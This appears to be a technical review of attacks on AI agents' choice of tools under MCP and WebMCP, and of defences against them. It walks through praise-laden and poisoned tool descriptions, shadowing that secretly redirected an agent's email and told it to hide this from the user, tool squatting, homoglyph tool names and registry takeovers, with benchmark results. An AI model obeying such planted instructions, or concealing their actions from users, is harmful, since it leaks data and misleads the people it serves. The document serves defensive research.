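| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 89.4 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
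| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 | 20.4 |

The fixed sentences beat ToolTweak's automated attack on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak's figures count only the best of its ten attempts. But paraphrasing removed much more of the fixed sentences' advantage than of ToolTweak's. One likely reason is that the host paraphrased only the descriptions, while ToolTweak also changes the names. When Sneh and colleagues offered models two tools that were identical except for names ending in 1 and 2, the models chose them at very different rates.

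Sneh and colleagues also tried to filter out manipulated descriptions by their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This failed because the manipulated descriptions were on average slightly easier to predict than the originals, and the two ranges almost completely overlapped. The manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, so a filter that combined length and perplexity might work better.

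All five services could do the job in these tests, so the harm was mainly to competitors. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) also tested praise for a tool that can't do the job. Wang showed GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini two tools at a time, changed one factor at a time, and fixed most of the main analysis in advance. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points in both models. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it about as much as a single superlative.

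Neither model chose a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which the model chose it from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. In one case, the user wanted to email 120 people and one tool could reach only three. Nano never chose that tool without praise, but chose it in 20% of trials with praise.

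Wang proposes that registries list limits in separate fields and keep sales text out of what the agent reads. For tasks with numeric limits, this raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Ordinary prose without praise reached 84%, so most of the gain came from weakening the effect of praise. Separate fields also make a claim easier to check, though a dishonest publisher can still enter a false number.

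In exploratory tests, Wang also told five models about the advertising. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of them, though such a label works only if someone other than the publisher applies it. A general warning in the system prompt had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it cut the share by 12 points.

In Wang's tests, the order of the listings influenced the choice more than praise did. When the two listings were identical, both GPT models chose the first one about 86% of the time. A host that always lists servers in the same order therefore favours some publishers even if every description is honest. Wang suggests randomising the order, but this would lose some of the benefit of caching, which is part of the reason MCP recommends a consistent order.

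### LLMCert-T and tools that adapt to the agent

A publisher can also watch which tools win and revise its own. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, built a test called LLMCert-T around this possibility. Their main experiment uses 300 tools from the Berkeley leaderboard, and each trial runs as follows:

1. The software draws a user request and rewords it.
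2. A small language model writes five new tools meant to mislead the agent. These are definitions only, with no working code behind them.
3. A retriever picks the ten most relevant tools from the original 300 and the five new ones.
4. The selector, another language model, chooses one of the ten.
5. A judge, also a language model, decides whether the chosen tool satisfies the request. If it doesn't, the trial fails.
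6. Otherwise, the first model sees what the selector chose and writes five replacement tools. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, for up to ten rounds.

A trial succeeds only if the selector makes a satisfactory choice in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each kind of attack and calculated a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest success probability still reasonably compatible with the results.

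In the experiment with tools that looked more official or up to date than the real ones, about 180 of the 1,000 trials succeeded. The bound is the value of p at which 180 or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

```
sum for j = 0 to 180 of  C(1000, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(1000 − j)  =  0.05

p = Beta⁻¹(0.95; 181, 820) ≈ 0.20
```

A rough check gives the same answer. The standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 1000), or about 0.012, and 0.18 + 1.645 × 0.012 is 0.20. If the true probability of success were higher than that, 180 or fewer successes in 1000 trials would be unlikely. The bound is therefore evidence of weakness, and a company that wanted reassurance about its own agent would need a lower bound.

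The bound was also about 0.20 when the new tools were near-duplicates of the right one, some with look-alike characters in their names. With the original tools, the selectors made a satisfactory choice 71% to 77% of the time. Comparing these figures exaggerates the damage, because the 0.20 bound covers ten choices in a row and the 71% to 77% covers only one. After a single round, the bounds were 0.50 for official-looking tools and 0.55 for near-duplicates.

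Repetition alone doesn't explain the rest of the fall. When the new tools did a related but different job, the bound after ten rounds was still 0.75. Feedback about the selector's choices mattered more. Without it, the same number of attempts with official-looking tools lowered the bound only to 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method.

A misleading tool can cause a failure by pushing the right tool off the short list or by being chosen over it when both are listed. With near-duplicates, the right tool was missing from the list in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. Yeon and colleagues then made the retriever always include a suitable tool and repeated the test with official-looking tools. The bound rose from 0.20 to 0.43, still below 0.50. In one logged case, the selector passed over a real room-booking tool for one that had an official label but couldn't book anything.

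They tried five defences. The numbers in brackets are the bounds when the attacking model knew about the defence and wrote its tools accordingly.

| Defence | Official-looking tools | Near-duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Remove near-duplicates and normalise characters before retrieval | 0.22 (0.19) | 0.45 (0.24) |
| Flag suspicious phrases in descriptions | 0.26 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.22) |
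| StruQ, which formats trusted and untrusted text differently | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.27 (0.22) |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.33 (0.27) |
| Reject descriptions with unusual perplexity | 0.23 (0.19) | 0.39 (0.24) |

Removing near-duplicates worked fairly well until the attacker adapted. The phrase filter was more useful against other attacks, raising the bound from 0.65 to 0.82 when new tools asked for administrator rights that the user didn't have. In the one-round test with official-looking tools, letting the agent retry failed calls twice with feedback also raised the bound, from 0.50 to 0.70. But a retry can't undo harm done by the first call, such as sending a confidential report to the wrong company.

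The test conditions favor the attacker. Few publishers could rewrite five tools after each choice by one particular agent, and a registry that limited updates would make this harder. With one new tool a round instead of five, the bound for official-looking tools was 0.39.

### Evidence on stronger models

The four selectors in the main LLMCert-T experiments were open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. Yeon and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tools tuned against each of the four, without changing the tools. The bounds were 0.40 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 when they tested one open model on tools tuned against another. Gemini was more resistant, but it might have done worse against tools tuned to its own choices.

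In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool with sales text over an equivalent one 68% of the time, a smaller bias than the other four models showed. With five tools, it chose the promoted one in 47% of trials, compared with 20% by chance. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the promoted tool every time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, with real MCP tools. One attack, which they call "name collision", is a case of tool squatting in which the attacker copies a tool and adds a version suffix to its name, so the two names are not identical. They tested it only in combination with a false error message from the copied tool, containing a harmful instruction that the agent must supposedly carry out to get a result.

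This combined attack succeeded in 14.6% of cases on average, the lowest rate of the twelve attacks tested. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 35% for Qwen3 8B. The attack succeeds only if the model chooses the copied tool and then obeys the message, so the success rate understates how often models chose the wrong tool.

GPT-5's 0% is especially uninformative because the model obeyed false error messages in only 1.3% of cases even without a choice of tools, so the combined attack would have failed almost regardless of which tool it chose. Zhang and colleagues also tested a more informative combination, in which they added praise to a tool's description and gave the tool an unnecessary argument for the language model's name. GPT-5 called the praised tool and filled in the argument in 86% of cases, so it was easy to attract with praise.

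In a rough comparison, praise apparently led DeepSeek-V3.1 to choose a tool much more often than a copied name with a suffix did. The model obeyed false errors 85% of the time when they were used alone, 14% when they were combined with a near-identical name, and 55% when they were combined with praise. If it still obeyed 85% of the time once it had chosen the tool, it chose the tool with the near-identical name in about 16% of cases and the praised tool in about 65%.

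Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern well. It completed 84% of its tasks under attack, nearly the highest rate, but attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time, slightly below the 40% average.

They also tested MCIP, a defence that uses a trained classifier to detect and block risky tool interactions. Across all models and attacks, it lowered the attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. For GPT-5, attack success fell by only 4 points, while completed tasks fell by 14.

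### Redirecting email without being called

In April 2025, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a false technical reason for sending all email to one address and an instruction not to mention this to the user. When the user asked for an email to someone else, Cursor sent it to the attacker's address, and the only visible sign was in the arguments of the call.

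The attacker's server received no call, so a log of tools used would have shown only the trusted email tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm calls, but its dialog hid much of the input even when expanded. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* describes a variant in which the malicious server first offers a harmless tool, then changes its description after the user approves it.

Li and Gao tried their similar adding tool in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and the only failure they report there was with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop was the only host that checked arguments. It sometimes blocked the call and showed a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. At other times it showed the same message but ran the tool anyway.

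The host also affected the success of tool poisoning, a related attack in which a tool's description contains an instruction to do something extra before calling the tool. In one test, the instruction was to get a private file, which the model could read with a tool built into the host. GPT-4o followed it in 80% of runs in Cursor, 40% in Cline and 20% in Windsurf. Each pairing had only five runs, so 20% is a single run, but the spread suggests that a host's own instructions can change how likely a model is to follow such instructions.

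Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged the planted instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed them anyway. Detecting a suspicious description is therefore not enough protection if the model can still act on it.

### Web pages that change their tools during a session

WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. A page can add or remove tools while the agent is working. Pages commonly load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and a compromised script could change the tools too. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this on four tasks, including a shop checkout and a business report sent by email. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent called a malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

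| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced a tool under the same name | 100 | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Registered the name before the real tool did | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78 | 38 | 62 | 81 |
| Hid that claim in a very long description | 35 | 0 | 72 | 85 |
| Combined a misleading description with a change to the available tools | 78 | 35 | 70 | 85 |

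The top two rows show tool squatting, in which the agent calls the right name but gets the wrong tool, so using a more capable model helps little. These attacks could be less conspicuous than the low completion rates suggest. Lee and colleagues point out that their malicious tools failed to do the original job. An attacker could instead return a convincing success message.

The tool described as a required step is partly a case of shadowing, because its description adds a step to the use of a trusted tool, such as calling an audit tool before sending an email. The attack works only if the agent calls the malicious tool, which wasn't necessary in Invariant Labs' test. The user's task usually still succeeds, which makes the leak harder to notice.

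Newer models were not consistently safer against this description. The attack's success rate fell from 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% with Opus 4.6, but rose from 72% with GPT-4o to 78% with GPT-5.4. The attack was more effective early in a task, succeeding 82% of the time when the tool appeared before any sensitive data and 28% when it appeared just before the final step.

Timing mattered more for replaced tools. In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked before the agent started and never worked at three later points. This is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, where the tool was also replaced after the session had begun, so the 100% figures for replacement during a session are less certain than they appear.

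Lee and colleagues also tried changing one part of a definition at a time. When they labeled the malicious tool as read-only, its average success rate was 87%. The tool's name probably accounts for much of that rate, because it suggested company auditing while the harmless comparison had a neutral name. In another test, a read-only label on a differently named tool succeeded only 6% of the time.

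They then tested two defences. One ties each tool name to the source that registered it and rejects the same name from any other source. The other limits which arguments a third-party tool may receive. Each reduced data leaks to 0% against the attacks it was meant for, and the agent completed tasks at about the same rate. The agent still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker, so a host can prevent the harm even if the model can still be persuaded.

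These defences ran in a program between the agent and an imitation of WebMCP, not in Chrome's own version. A real browser would need a way to determine which source has a right to each name, because a rule that only rejects later duplicates would protect a malicious script that registered first. It would also need to track where each script came from, because browsers normally give a page's third-party scripts the same privileges as the page itself.

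### Screening, isolation and argument checks

Limiting what a third-party tool receives would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because the email went through the trusted tool. One alternative is to find the misleading description before the user installs the server. Li and Gao built a scanner, MCPInspect, and ran it on servers from four registries, which together listed about 52,500 servers. It found suspicious or vulnerable descriptions on 18 servers.

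Because malicious servers are so rare, screening for them takes a lot of work. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 52,500 servers, reviewers would have to examine about 525 honest ones to find a handful of malicious ones. Screening descriptions also misses instructions that arrive later in a tool's results. In Li and Gao's poisoning tests, false error messages succeeded more often than misleading descriptions.

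Invariant Labs recommends stricter boundaries between servers. For example, a host could show the model only the mail server's definitions while it writes an email. The adding tool's description would then be absent from the prompt, which removes the cause of shadowing for that call. But many useful tasks combine servers. An agent that reads a calendar and then emails the people invited needs information from both, and the calendar text could still contain instructions that the model reads when it writes the email.

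Checking the call's arguments against the user's request addresses the harm more directly. In the Dana example, her address is already in the conversation. If the model returns a different address that appears only in another tool's description, the host can block the call or show the user both addresses. The check doesn't depend on the host's model or on how persuasive the description is.

Checking an email's recipient address will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, such as when an agent correctly looks up the address in a contacts tool. To handle such cases, the host needs a record of where each value came from and a rule about which sources may supply a recipient. The email's body is much harder to check because the model is supposed to write new text there, and a misleading tool description could have led it to include something confidential.

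## Look-alike and invisible characters in tool names

A host that rejects duplicate tool names needs a rule for when two names count as the same. If the rule is an exact character match, a publisher can get past it by replacing one letter with another that looks identical.

### One name, two spellings

Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, used in Russian, is U+0430. These two letters are homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) defines as characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points.

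Suppose server A, the company's mail service, offers `send_email`, and server B offers a tool whose name has the Cyrillic letter in eighth place:

```
server A    send_email    eighth character U+0061    stored as 61
server B    send_emаil    eighth character U+0430    stored as D0 B0
```

When two tool names differ only in letters that many fonts draw identically, a person sees the same name twice. The names still differ under an exact comparison, so they pass the duplicate check and each gets an entry in the resolver's table.

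The model receives different tokens for the two look-alike names. The developer paultendo explains in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface* that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, learn common words as single units. "Assumes" is one token, but it becomes several if its first letter is Cyrillic. The model may still read them as the same word because the other letters and the surrounding text suggest it.

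The user and the model can therefore confuse two tools that the host treats as distinct. A host that adds server prefixes only when names conflict, as Zed does, would detect no conflict here and add no prefixes. The confirmation box would then show what looks like `send_email` whichever tool the model had picked. The model could also choose server B's tool but write its name with the usual Latin letter, and a correct resolver would then call server A's tool. Prefixing every tool name would avoid most of this, as long as the host assigns the prefixes.

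Unicode also has invisible characters and characters that change the display order of text, so the text a person reviews may differ from the text the model receives. Programmers faced the same problem in 2021, when Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson published Trojan Source, a set of attacks that make a reviewer see different code from what the compiler processes. The disclosure covered both reordered text and homoglyphs in names. Makers of compilers, editors and code review tools responded by adding checks for both, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

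### Running the name through three checks

Under an **ASCII-only rule**, the host rejects any tool name that contains a character above U+007F. That limit allows the 128 ASCII characters, which include unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Server A's name passes, and server B's fails at the eighth character. The rule is simple and doesn't need a list of look-alikes, but it also rejects legitimate names in Russian or Chinese and French names with accents.

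**NFKC normalisation.** Unicode often allows more than one way to store the same text. For example, é can be one code point, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts these variants to a standard form. NFKC, one of four such forms, also replaces stylistic variants, such as a mathematical bold I, with the ordinary letter. A host can normalise two tool names before comparing them.

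NFKC leaves `send_emаil`, spelled with a Cyrillic а, unchanged, so it still differs from the Latin `send_email`. NFKC merges only characters that Unicode defines as equivalent, and Unicode treats the Cyrillic а and the Latin a as separate letters even though they look alike.

**The skeleton comparison.** This method does test for resemblance. It comes from Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), which has a table that maps characters to the ones they look like. For a left-to-right name such as this one, the host computes a skeleton as follows:

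1. Split combined characters into their parts, so that é becomes e plus an accent.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each character with its entry in the look-alike table, if it has one.
4. Repeat the first step, in case the replacements introduced new combined characters.

Two names are confusable if their skeletons are equal:

```
X and Y are confusable  if and only if  skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)
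```

For server B's tool, the first two steps change nothing. The third replaces the Cyrillic а with a Latin a, and since every other letter is the same in both names, the skeletons match. The host can then reject the second tool or ask the user about it.

No single check catches every imitation:

| Imitation of `send_email` | ASCII-only rule | Compare after NFKC | Compare skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
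| Cyrillic а in place of a | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Digit 1 in place of l, `send_emai1` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Old-fashioned long s, `ſend_email` | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The long s is one of 31 characters that NFKC and the look-alike table convert differently, according to paultendo. NFKC turns it into an s, the letter it stands for, while the table turns it into an f, the letter it looks like. A host that enforces ASCII names and then compares skeletons would catch all three imitations.

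The skeleton method depends on the table being complete. In *The new DDoS*, discussed below, paultendo reports 793 pairs that the table lacks, found by comparing images of characters in common fonts. Some of these pairs look alike only in particular fonts. paultendo lists ŧ as a match for t in Geneva, for example, but the bar across it is easy to see in many other fonts. paultendo also publishes a free library that detects these pairs, and so has a reason to emphasise the gap.

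The table can also produce false alarms. It puts characters into groups, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, the method treats X and Z as confusable even if few people would mix them up. The Unicode Consortium chose this grouping because measuring how close each pair looks would take much more computation and data. The table changes between versions of Unicode, so a host that stores skeletons must recompute them after an update.

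A skeleton comparison needs two names. If the user has installed only server B, the host has no genuine `send_email` in its list, so the comparison doesn't detect the look-alike. A registry could compare a new name with every name it lists, but it would find many more matches between legitimate tools.

A mixed-script check examines one name at a time. The host looks up which alphabets each letter belongs to and flags the name if no single alphabet contains them all. It would flag `send_emаil`, which mixes Latin and Cyrillic. But some English words, such as the standard's example "scope", can be spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes and would pass the check.

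### Merging names that should stay apart

Cleaning up names too aggressively can give two different tools the same name. `get-user` and `get_user` are both valid MCP names, and a server could offer them as separate tools. If a host replaces every dash with an underscore, the names become identical, and one tool may replace the other in the resolver's table.

In some systems, a dash in a tool's name shows where the tool comes from. Narrative's *invalid caller tool name* describes a data platform that accepts tools from MCP servers and tools that the calling program defines. An MCP tool's full name joins the server's alias and the tool's own name with a dash, and the names of the caller's tools may not contain dashes. The platform uses only the dash to tell the two kinds apart. If a program changed `mail-send` to `mail_send` before the platform processed it, the platform would mistake the MCP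 tool for one of the caller's.

Converting tool names to a single case would cause a similar problem, because MCP names are case-sensitive and `getUser` would merge with `getuser`. The Unicode Consortium advised this conversion for identifiers in the previous version of its standard, to reduce the number of look-alikes.

Spotify had a serious version of this problem in 2013. As paultendo recounts, an attacker could register a username in small raised capitals that looked like BIGBIRD. Spotify's software converted it to "BIGBIRD" the first time and to "bigbird" the second, so a password reset for the attacker's account applied to the real bigbird's account. Skeletons avoid this fault because computing the skeleton of a skeleton gives the same skeleton.

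A safer design uses the cleaned-up name only to look for conflicts. The host routes the call by the original name and the identifier it assigned to the server. A false match then leads to a warning or a rejected tool, but it can't send the call to the wrong server.

### Which software rejects non-ASCII names

Two major model providers already limit tool names to ASCII, while MCP's Python kit only warns about other characters:

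| Software | Characters in a tool name | Response to Cyrillic а |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's model interface | English letters, digits, `_` and `-` | Rejects it |
| OpenAI's model interface | English letters, digits, `_` and `-` | Rejects it |
| MCP's Python kit for servers | The same, plus dots | Logs a warning and registers the tool |

Anthropic requires every tool name to match a pattern. The code in one of OpenAI's libraries allows the same characters and limits names to 64 characters. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quotes the pattern that the API applied, and another reports that it rejected a 66-character name. The check in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK returns "False" for a name with a Cyrillic letter, so a server developer could easily block such names.

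A look-alike name can therefore pass from server to host and fail only when the host contacts the model provider. The rejection protects the user from choosing the wrong tool, but it may also stop the agent from working, as happened in Zed when a server's name contained a space.

To avoid such failures, a host may repair names before it sends them. If it deletes the Cyrillic letter, server B's tool becomes `send_emil`, which is misspelled but still distinct. If it substitutes the nearest English letter, the tool becomes `send_email`, a duplicate of server A's. The host should check for duplicates after the repair as well as before, as Strands does for agent names.

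The providers' patterns apply only to the name field of a tool definition, so a tool's description can still contain a look-alike of another tool's name. Cursor now writes tool descriptions to files for the model to look up. A host with that design could show the model a Cyrillic name as ordinary text, which the provider doesn't check against the pattern, so the host needs its own rule for tool names.

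### How well models read look-alike text

Strong models usually understand ordinary text that contains homoglyphs. In the largest test of this kind on recent commercial models described here, paultendo, in *The new DDoS*, made more than 130 calls to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models reviewed two contracts and a set of medical instructions, some with look-alike letters in important words. These are the results for the two stronger models:

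| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract clauses covered, with up to 12 substitutions | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Altered words such as "not" read correctly, over five runs | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Key clause read correctly with 57% of lower-case letters replaced | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Each "not" in the medical text read correctly | 28 of 28 in all 3 runs | 28 of 28 in all 3 runs |
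| Altered text mentioned without prompting | 0 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |

The heavily altered contract was 4,567 tokens long for GPT-5.2, compared with 881 for the original, so the models were reading very different input. Haiku was a poor test of the effect because it covered only 10 of the 23 clauses even in the original contract.

GPT-5.2 listed the look-alike letters when paultendo asked whether anyone had tampered with the contract, but never mentioned them while reviewing it. An agent asked to email Dana isn't told to look for odd letters either, so it could choose a tool with a look-alike name without mentioning it.

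Reading look-alike characters as the letters they resemble was the right outcome for a contract, where "nоt" should mean "not", but in a tool list it may cause confusion. A model that reads two tools' names as `send_email` has to choose between them by their descriptions or their order, and each publisher controls its own tool's description.

Models can also misread a look-alike when the context suggests something else. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, looked for ways to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. They took 69 text-only mathematics questions, changed details where necessary, and replaced a few characters with look-alikes. On average, they needed 1.54 attempts per question to get a wrong answer from ChatGPT and 1.67 from Gemini.

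Alexander and colleagues took a well-known puzzle about an 8-gallon jug and replaced the 8 with a character that people read as a 6. Gemini answered the original 8-gallon version. The models had substituted what the context suggested, which works for "liability" in a contract but not for a number that the context doesn't determine. Because Alexander and colleagues chose characters that the models had failed to identify when asked directly, their results show that some look-alikes mislead strong models, but not that a common one such as the Cyrillic а would.

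Smaller models handle these characters less well. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B produced Cyrillic text in response to 23 of 300 prompts containing homoglyphs. A model that did this in a tool call could return a name that isn't in the host's table.

Small text classifiers can fail badly on look-alike characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 59% when look-alikes replaced 20% of the characters, because common tokens became rare or unknown ones. Name matching may be especially fragile. paultendo cites a study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov in which FinBERT, a small model for financial text, failed to link 99.1% of altered headlines to the right company's shares. A host that screens tool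 descriptions with a small model could miss text that its main model reads easily.

### The shortage of tests on tool names

Evidence on look-alike tool names is scarce, and none of the experiments described here isolates their effect on which tool a current model chooses. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists names with look-alike Unicode characters but does not measure their effect.

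The closest recent experiment is in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026), which gave five models a legitimate tool and an attacker's tool from another server. It varied the name, description and input schema of the attacker's tool in twelve combinations. The attack worked best when the tool had the same name as the legitimate one, a description suited to the task and a compatible schema. In these cases GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which provider to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did some of each.

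However, the attacker's name was always either an exact copy or completely unrelated, so names that differ by one Cyrillic letter were not tested. Such a name might work as well as an exact copy if the model treats the Cyrillic letter as its Latin look-alike, or less well if the unusual tokens make the model less likely to choose the tool. Anbiaee and colleagues also found that a compatible schema and an official-sounding description could cause confusion without a shared name, so a strict rule about which characters names may contain would not remove the problem.

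*MCPSecBench* (2025) reports that three MCP hosts always chose a malicious tool when its name was nearly identical to a real tool's. Near-identical names also include misspellings and added suffixes, so this isn't specific evidence about homoglyphs. Yeon and colleagues used Cyrillic letters in LLMCert-T, but only together with other changes and mainly on small open models.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers would give a model two tools with the same description and schema, and with names that differ only by one look-alike letter. They would swap the tools' order between trials to cancel out any preference for the first tool. They would also need to record the exact code points the model returned, because both names would look like `send_email` in a log. Since the main commercial interfaces reject names with such letters, researchers would have to use an open model or show the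 tool list as ordinary text.

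## Signed tool definitions and registries that verify who owns a name

A tool's name doesn't show who published the tool, even if the name is unique and uses only plain English letters. Anyone could have called a package `postmark-mcp`. To know who published a tool, a host needs evidence that an impostor can't copy. Most proposals get this evidence from digital signatures, a registry that checks publishers, or both.

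### Listings that a stranger could take over

Many MCP registries store only a link to each server's code. In mid-2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries, four of which use such links. More than 99% of the 52,539 servers listed in those four were in GitHub repositories. A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's account name, which can later belong to someone else.

GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. The new owner can recreate the old repository, and the registry's listing then leads to the new owner's code while still appearing to belong to the original developer. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which led to accounts that no longer existed.

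Renaming a GitHub account creates a less visible problem, because GitHub forwards the old link to the new address. The forwarding stops when someone else registers the old name and creates a repository at the old address. Li and Gao found 304 listings that strangers could take over this way. In 139 cases, the developer's new account also had a listing with the same server name, so a user could easily pick the exposed one by mistake.

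| Registry | Listings under renamed accounts | Listings under deleted accounts | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mcp.so | 98 | 111 | 209 |
| MCP Store | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| MCP Market | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 304 | 212 | 516 |

Together, these are about 1% of the listings in the four registries. They are opportunities for attack, but Li and Gao don't report that anyone had used them. Li and Gao checked whether each account existed on GitHub, which doesn't show whether the 90 days had passed. They may also have counted a server twice if it was listed in two registries.

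An npm package's name is also poor evidence of who published it. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these developers probably just wrote separate servers for the same product, but a user can't tell from the names which one the product's owner made.

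### Building a record that a host can check

Suppose the company that runs server A wants hosts to recognise its `send_email` tool. It could proceed as follows:

1. It puts the definition in a fixed form. JSON, the format of tool definitions, allows the same content to have different spacing and a different order of fields. The company removes the optional spaces and sorts the field names, so that any software that repeats the process gets exactly the same bytes.
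2. It adds its own identity and a version number to the record.
3. It computes the record's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
4. It signs the digest with a private key that only the company has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't produce a new one.
5. At installation, the host checks the signature, shows the user the definition, and saves the approved version and digest. Saving a digest for later comparison is called pinning.
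6. Before each call, the host compares the current definition with the saved digest.

For version 1.0.0 of the company's tool, the fixed form is a single line:

```json
{"description":"Send an email to one recipient.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},"subject":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["to","body"],"type":"object"},"name":"send_email","publisher":"mail.example.com","version":"1.0.0"}
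```

The company and the host then do these calculations:

```
D = SHA-256( fixed form of the record )
s = Sign( company's private key, D )

the host accepts the signature if Verify( company's public key, D, s ) is true
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit digest. A particular altered record has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, of having the same digest as the original, so the host can treat records with equal digests as identical.

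The fixed form has to keep every difference that matters. One of the schemes described below sorts the items in lists as well as the field names. This is harmless for its own documents because their lists are unordered sets. But in a tool definition, a list's order can affect which arguments are valid or how the model reads them, so sorting would give two different definitions the same digest.

Each check answers a different question and relies on a different party:

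| Check | What a pass shows | Whom the host trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The digest matches the saved one | The definition is the one the user approved | Itself, to store the digest safely |
| The signature is valid | Someone with the private key signed this record | The publisher, to keep the key private |
| The key belongs to the named publisher | The right organisation signed the record | Whoever linked the key to the organisation |
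| The version is no older than the saved one | The host isn't going back to an outdated definition | The publisher, to number versions honestly |

The link between key and organisation is the hardest to establish. Server B can create its own key in seconds and sign a record containing the name `mail.example.com`. The signature will be valid for B's key, so the host must already know which key the company uses.

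Pinning the key protects existing users better than new ones. If a stranger registers the name of a deleted GitHub account and recreates its server, the stranger won't have the old owner's private key. A host that saved the old public key will detect the change, but someone installing the server for the first time has no earlier key to compare and depends on the registry or another party to vouch for the current one.

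The host must also check the exact copy of the definition that it shows the model. Otherwise, a server could send a harmless definition for the check and a different one when the host next asks for its tools.

### One changed word

Suppose the description changes from "Send an email to one recipient" to "Send an email to every recipient". The name and schema stay the same, but the model may now use the tool for quite different requests. The new digest won't match the saved one. What the host should do next depends on who made the change and how:

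| What happened | Signature | Version | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder edited the definition without the key | Invalid | 1.0.0 | Refuse it |
| The company signed the change as a new version | Valid | 1.1.0 | Show the change and ask the user |
| The company signed the change under the old number | Valid | 1.0.0 | Warn the user and ask again |
| Server B signed the changed definition with its own key | Invalid for the company's key | Any | Refuse it as the company's tool |

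*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes a similar procedure. A publisher signs a tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions. The host stores a digest of what the user approves. If the digest changes but the version number does not, the host reports tampering and asks for approval again.

An attacker might also send an old definition that the company did sign, perhaps because that version asked for broader permissions. The signature is valid, so only the version number shows that the definition is outdated. ETDI leaves the response to each host's policy. Its sample code logs a warning about the older version, then records it as the approved one without asking the user. A developer who copied this code without adding a policy would let attackers undo a security fix.

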